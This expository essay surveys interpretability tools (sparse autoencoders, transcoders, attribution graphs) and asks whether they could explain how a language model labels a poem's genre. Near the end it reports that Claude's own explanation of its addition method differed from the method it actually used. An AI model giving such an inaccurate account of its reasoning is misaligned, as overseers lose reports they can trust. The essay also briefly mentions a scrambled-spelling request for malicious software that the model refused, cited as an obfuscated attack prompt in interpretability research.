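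Modern language models produce text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so a researcher must first decide which output to explain. For genre, a natural choice is the difference between the scores for "elegy" and "obituary" as the next token. The methods are otherwise the same as for a classifier. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares gradient times input, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and LIME, which repeatedly hides random words and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. It covers six language models but only seven prompts, too few to show how any method would perform on a whole genre.

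Researchers often judge such methods by hiding the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the output changes. Aghababaei and colleagues call this comprehensiveness, and pair it with a test of whether those words alone can reproduce the output. Both tests check the scores against the model's behaviour, but a method can do well on them by finding a few influential words, even if it misses the rest.

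*DMDIntel* (2026) reports an example from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that people have labelled for hate speech. Hiding the words that integrated gradients scored highest caused large drops in accuracy, but the method often concentrated on a small set of openly abusive words and overlooked others that mattered because of their context. *DMDIntel* proposes a competing method, which is a reason to emphasise this weakness. If the same happened with Goldsmith's mock elegy, the scores would pick out "death" and "sad" and miss the comic ending.

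Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their scores are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored internal features instead of words. They found that methods which agreed with one another agreed poorly with the effects of changing those features.

For genre, word scores may be most reliable for choosing which experiments to run. A researcher could score the words of several hundred elegies, replace those that repeatedly score high with neutral words of the same length and stress, and count how often the model's genre label changes. Replacing the words in pairs as well would show whether their effects add up or depend on each other, which single-word scores cannot show.

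## Tracing the path from words to a genre judgement

Word scores connect the words of a poem to the label "elegy" without describing the computation in between. In circuit tracing, a researcher tries to fill that gap by breaking the network's computation for one prompt into named steps and mapping how each step affects the next. The steps must be built from parts with stable meanings. Most neurons don't have a stable meaning, so the researcher first has to look for parts that do.

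### Rewriting a vector as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes an activation vector x from the language model and computes a longer list of numbers f, with one number for each feature in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU is the threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is a direction, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The dictionary can hold many more features than x has numbers, as it must if the model stores features in superposition.

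Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty that grows with the activations, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy of x. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Nobody gives the autoencoder any labels. Researchers name a feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most, or by showing those texts to a language model and asking for a description.

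### From autoencoders to transcoders

An autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the network. It does not show how the features in one layer produce those in the next, because the thresholds in the feed-forward step between them combine features differently for different inputs. A transcoder replaces that step. It receives the vector x that enters the step and learns to predict the vector y that comes out, so its error term is ‖y − ŷ‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖². A fixed weight then connects each feature to each later one along the residual stream. This weight is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature adds and the direction the later feature measures.

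In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

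The researchers then replaced the feed-forward steps in the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder. The altered model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This fidelity falls far short of a match on "nearly all texts", but the test was harder than average because it left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident.

### Building a graph for one prompt

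An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention shares and the rescaling between layers.
2. Replace the feed-forward steps with transcoder features. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the output matches the original exactly.
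3. Hold the attention shares and the rescaling at their recorded values.
4. Calculate an edge from each active feature to each later one, as the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Do the same for the starting vectors, the error terms and the output scores.
5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output.
6. Name the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
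7. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

When attention and rescaling are held fixed, the edges coming into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so we can calculate exactly how much each one contributed on this prompt.

In one example, the prompt names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and then opens a bracket with the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and from those features to the output. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for one word, the features for its first letter weakened.

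In an invented example of a graph for an elegy, the prompt is a short poem containing the line "We buried her in May", followed by the words "This poem is an".

| From | To | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| burial, at "buried" | mourning in verse | 1.1 |
| a woman who has died, at "her" | mourning in verse | 0.6 |
| short lines, at the line breaks | mourning in verse | 0.8 |
| error term | mourning in verse | 0.5 |
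| mourning in verse | output score for "elegy" | 1.8 |
| name a kind of poem, at "This poem is an" | output score for "elegy" | 0.9 |

The first four edges add up to 3.0. If the threshold for "mourning in verse" is 1, the feature is active and raises the score for "elegy". Someone reading the table could easily take it for a rule that a burial, a dead woman and short lines make an elegy.

Researchers have produced graphs of how a model writes verse, but not of how it names the verse's genre. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* describes how Claude selects a rhyming word before writing the line that leads to it. When the researchers changed that word, Claude wrote a completely different line. This is good evidence that a graph can reveal a step that isn't visible in the output.

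### Genre features in a music generator

Some of the clearest genre features in a dictionary come from music. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, studied two sizes of MusicGen, a transformer that generates audio. They ran about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, through the models and trained four autoencoders at each of five layers in each model. They then discarded every feature active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the test clips, which left 4,697 features, half of them from a single autoencoder on an early layer of the larger model.

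One feature responded to hardstyle techno, a kind of electronic dance music, and another to Baroque harpsichord and similar string writing. Others fitted no standard category, such as one for romantic pop piano with the rigid timing of a computer. The researchers picked these examples and labelled them by hand. They did not report how much hardstyle the hardstyle feature missed, so its name describes only the clips that activated it most. The filter would also have removed any feature that reliably detected a genre making up more than a quarter of the clips.

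Singh and colleagues tested whether the features affected the music by adding their directions while the model followed the prompt "Simple melody". By an automatic measure, this made the music more similar to the feature's own examples for 15 to 35% of features, depending on the autoencoder. This is weak evidence, since a change with no systematic effect might raise the similarity about half the time. A listening test gave stronger evidence. Ten people heard a clip steered towards the feature, an unsteered clip and a clip steered in a random direction, and chose the one that best matched an example of the feature. They chose the clip steered towards the feature 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times. The test included only the 50 features that were easiest to steer.

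### Chords that form a ring

Some musical concepts may have no single feature because they consist of relations between features. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, made copies of songs at neighbouring pitches and trained three autoencoders together, one for each pitch. They forced all three to use the same dictionary positions for the same moment of music, so a position that stood for a C major chord in one autoencoder would tend to stand for C sharp major in the next. They could then link each feature to the one a semitone higher by matching directions between the autoencoders.

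In both audio models the researchers studied, some of these links formed rings of 12 features, one for each major chord or one for each minor chord. Once a person had identified one or two of the chords, they could name the rest from their order in the ring. When the researchers supplied the times of the chord changes, the features from the better model identified the chords' root notes about as well as a probe trained on labels.

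The result on musical key is more relevant to genre. In one of the two models, Lin and Xia found a ring for the subdominant, the chord on the fourth note of the scale, which indicates the key. They found no ring for the tonic, the home chord, although a linear probe could detect it. They suggest that the probe may have derived the tonic from other information, since a simple formula gives a song's key from its chords. Similarly, a probe might decode "elegy" by combining features for death, verse and praise in a model that has no feature for elegy.

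Their method cannot be used to find genre in the same way, because it depends on an exact operation. Raising the pitch by a semitone turns one chord into another and restores the original chord after 12 repetitions. Nobody knows of an operation that turns an elegy into an ode, then an ode into a ballad, and eventually leads back to an elegy.

### Why pop had no feature of its own

Genre labels and autoencoder features can also differ in breadth. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers that predict which film or song a person will choose next. The networks learned only from the order of people's choices, without titles, audio or genre labels. Any information about genre in their activations therefore came from patterns in those choices, which is close to Underwood's view of genres as social institutions.

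The researchers trained autoencoders on these activations and found the feature that correlated best with each genre. They compared it with the best of the 64 numbers in the layer's own output vector, which they call neurons. For films, the average correlation was 0.44 for the features and 0.20 for the neurons. The features varied a great deal:

| Genre | Share of the data | Correlation with the best feature | Share of the genre on which the feature was active |
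|---|---|---|---|
| K-pop | 3% | 0.88 | 97% |
| Horror films | 7% | 0.71 | 89% |
| Film drama | 47% | 0.32 | 37% |
| Pop | 45% | 0.23 | 34% |

For pop, one of the original neurons did much better than any autoencoder feature. Klenitskiy and colleagues explain that the network itself reflected pop because it was the most common genre, but that pop was too broad for the autoencoder, whose features captured only subsets of it. The film dictionary's features also tended to be narrow, with separate ones for Episode I and Episode IV as well as one for *Star Wars* films in general.

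A good feature for a genre can still be useful. When the researchers set the science fiction feature high for one user, all the recommended films were science fiction. But a feature's label may be wrong. In a second network, raising the best feature for westerns mainly led to more war film recommendations.

### A classifier rebuilt from described features

This research has come closest to readable rules for a kind of text in work on AI writing. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on about 610,000 examples to separate machine-written documents from human ones. They trained autoencoders on four of its layers and had Gemini, another Google model, describe each feature in 20 words or fewer. They tested each description by having Gemini use it to predict how active the feature would be on other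 documents. They kept only the features whose descriptions led to accurate predictions, and fitted a weighted sum of those features.

The rebuilt classifier had an F1 score of 0.968, compared with 0.980 for the original detector and 0.779 for a classifier that used more than 930 ordinary linguistic features, such as punctuation and function words. These scores measure accuracy, not how closely the rebuilt classifier matches the detector. On three sets of documents from new sources, the scores of the detector and the rebuilt classifier ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and differed by at most 0.04 on any one set.

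Many of the descriptions refer to real cues. In academic peer reviews, one feature responded to double colons after bold headings and was active in 11 human reviews and 54,293 GPT-4o reviews. Another responded to "I" at the start of a sentence and was far more common in human reviews. A reader could check for either cue without running a network. But neither is enough alone. Another feature was active in 96,612 GPT-4o reviews, so a rule based only on the double-colon feature would miss at least 44% of all the GPT-4o reviews.

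Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions captured what mattered to the predictions. They had Gemini rewrite machine-written documents in three rounds to remove the described features, and 60 to 100% of the predictions changed to "human". Simply asking it to make the text sound more human changed at most 8.7%. But when they compared some of the descriptions with exact search patterns, only about half were accurate, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a description might mention a word when the feature responded to that word only after another particular word.

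Someone who applied the descriptions by hand would therefore get different activations from the network's, and would still have to add up many weighted features. The method's output is more readable than a list of neurons, but a person could not memorise it. The method may not have been necessary for the peer reviews, since the classifier with ordinary linguistic features reached an F1 score of at least 0.994.

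### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it is less like a rule than a weighted sum of described features is. Its edges might not apply to a prose version of the same text, which would have different attention shares, different error terms and perhaps different active features. In the illustration, removing the edge for short lines would lower the input to "mourning in verse" from 3.0 to 2.2, which is still above the threshold. The graph therefore seems to predict that the model would also label a prose version an elegy, but that prediction relies on edges from the original prompt.

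Researchers could look for a general rule in the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to understand. When they listed the strongest weights to a feature that promotes the names of games, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games. This is the interference described earlier, now among millions of features. Weighting the connections by how often features were active together made the list more sensible, but this meant relying on data again instead of the weights alone.

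Part of the activation also remains unexplained. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, and the one for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. The error terms guarantee that a graph gives the right output, so a correct output doesn't show that the named features are enough to explain it. When one prompt requested malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. A genre judgement about an elegy in seventeenth-century spelling might be similarly hard to trace.

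Attention causes a different problem, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text after "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. In research on genre, having the model answer with a letter prevents a steering vector from simply promoting the word "elegy", but it also gives the model the kind of task that the graph did not explain.

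Finally, the graphs normally show only active features, but inactive features can matter just as much. A model might label a poem a sincere elegy partly because nothing in it activated a feature for mockery. To find that feature, a researcher would have to compare the poem with a similar one that did activate it, such as Goldsmith's.

### Narrow features and changing dictionaries

Broad features tend to split into narrow ones, partly because of the training objective. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, death had the direction (1, 0) and verse had (−0.5, 0.87). A poem about a death has the vector (0.5, 0.87). To rebuild it from separate features for death and verse, the autoencoder needs an activation of 1 for each, which adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature for "verse about a death", with the direction (0.5, 0.87), rebuilds the same vector and adds only λ. If such poems are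 common enough to justify a separate feature in the dictionary, training favours the narrower feature.

Once a network has a feature for death in poems, its general feature for death can be inactive on poems, even though poems often mention death. Researchers call this absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Labelling that feature "American cities" would usually be right, but it would be wrong for the two largest cities.

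They also wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" but found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but their features were even narrower, which makes it harder to find one as broad as a genre. Researchers usually deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, but then the person doing the grouping supplies the general category.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can also produce different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues list instability between random starting points as a known failure of the method. Klenitskiy and colleagues averaged five training runs for each setting because the match with film genres fluctuated. Some features are more stable, such as one for distorted rock that Singh and colleagues found at the same layer with three different autoencoder settings. A researcher who claimed to have found a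 model's feature for elegy would need to show at least that much agreement.

### Different graphs for the same answer

Even with perfect feature names, more than one graph might fit. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and requires the model to name the country that goes with Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. Both graphs account for the same answer from the same model, and the shorter one is easier to read. The researchers warn that it may also be less faithful, because it would hide any real interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features in the intermediate layers.

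Interventions can help researchers choose between graphs. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers changed features in both the original model and its replacement, the results were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. A genre label depends on a whole text and probably on many layers, so these differences matter more for genre than for a choice the model makes in one or two steps.

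Making a graph small enough to read costs more accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which gives the share of the influential inputs that come from named parts of the graph instead of from error terms or removed parts. For one acronym prompt, the trade-off was:

| Parts kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could probably remember a graph with 27 parts, but it would leave out more than 40% of the influence. The graph was also for an acronym, which depends on far less of the text than a judgement of genre does.

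### How often graphs give insight

In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. This figure is hard to use because it depends on which prompts the team chose and what its members found satisfying. The published examples come from the successful quarter, and even they describe only part of what the model computed.

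Later work has not produced a better figure. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications of the graphs by researchers from five organisations, so the method does not depend on one company's models. Arora and colleagues showed in 2026 that a compact circuit can be built from neurons, which may make a transcoder unnecessary in some cases. But Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems in their 2026 survey. None of this work measures how often a graph explains a genre label.

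### Networks that people have worked out completely

The best argument for optimism is that researchers have fully explained some small networks. Barez and colleagues point to work on arithmetic, including a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of transformers trained on modular addition, which works like hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network represented numbers as angles and combined them with standard identities such as

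cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine is 270 degrees and five is 150. The identity for the cosine of the sum gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the one for the sine gives 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Here people can state both the rule the outputs follow and how the network carries it out.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In weight-sparse training, developers force most weights to be zero. If each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, tracing its inputs back through three layers can lead to almost 69 billion paths. With only ten nonzero incoming weights per neuron, there are at most 1,000. The resulting circuits are easier to interpret, but the networks are less capable for their size. A sparse network's circuits would also explain how an existing model labels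 elegies only if both networks had learned the same method.

Barez and colleagues use the term "ambitious interpretability" for the aim of understanding a network's mechanisms completely. Its supporters can point out that the tools are new and have improved with scale. In the experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, larger transcoders reproduced the models better and had features that were easier to interpret. A complete account would also let researchers predict how a model will label an untested kind of parody, which partial accounts cannot do.

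### The case for partial tools

The same survey uses the term "pragmatic interpretability" for work that judges a method by whether it helps with a particular task. By that standard, sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than ordinary probes. In another evaluation, which covered 500 concepts, asking the model to include a concept in its answer worked better than steering with a feature. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority.

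Peng and colleagues argue that these tests all begin with a concept someone has already chosen. Autoencoders have an advantage when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. In one project, researchers used them to find concepts, such as surprise, that predicted how many readers would engage with a news headline. Surprise is a familiar concept, but nobody had to guess in advance that it would matter.

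This suggests that a probe is the better tool for detecting "elegy", because it is a known concept. The cues a model relies on may be unknown, and an autoencoder could help find candidates. A researcher could list the features that are more active on poems the model labels "elegy" than on other poems, turn the features' descriptions into cues, and rewrite poems to test the cues one at a time and in pairs. This might reveal a surprising cue even if most of the model's computation remained unexplained.

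The two views differ more over what people need than over the evidence. A library that wants to find elegies can manage with a partial account, but a scholar studying what the model has learned about elegy cannot be sure the missing part is unimportant.

### Whether genre resembles arithmetic

Arithmetic is easier to study than most genres because people know the right answer and a short rule for it before they examine the network, and they can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran the language model Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could plot exactly when each feature was active. Nobody can list every poem, and scholars disagree about how to label the poems they have.

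Even so, the network added numbers through a large collection of overlapping shortcuts, although its outputs followed a rule that a child can learn. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91, although treating both last digits as 6 would give 92. In the smaller model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition. The Decoder reports that Claude's own explanation described a different method from the one it had used, so the explanation was no help.

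The researchers also found that they had mislabelled features when they looked only at examples from ordinary text. They thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check every sum. Someone who named a feature "mourning" after reading its top 20 passages could not check every possible passage, and might not find out that the feature ignored mourning for animals.

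Some genres, such as the sonnet, have a property that a program can count. Researchers could generate thousands of test poems that differ only in their number of lines. If a model relied on that number, they might well find the features that track it and check them almost as thoroughly as those for addition. Elegy has no such obvious property, so researchers would first have to decide what to count.
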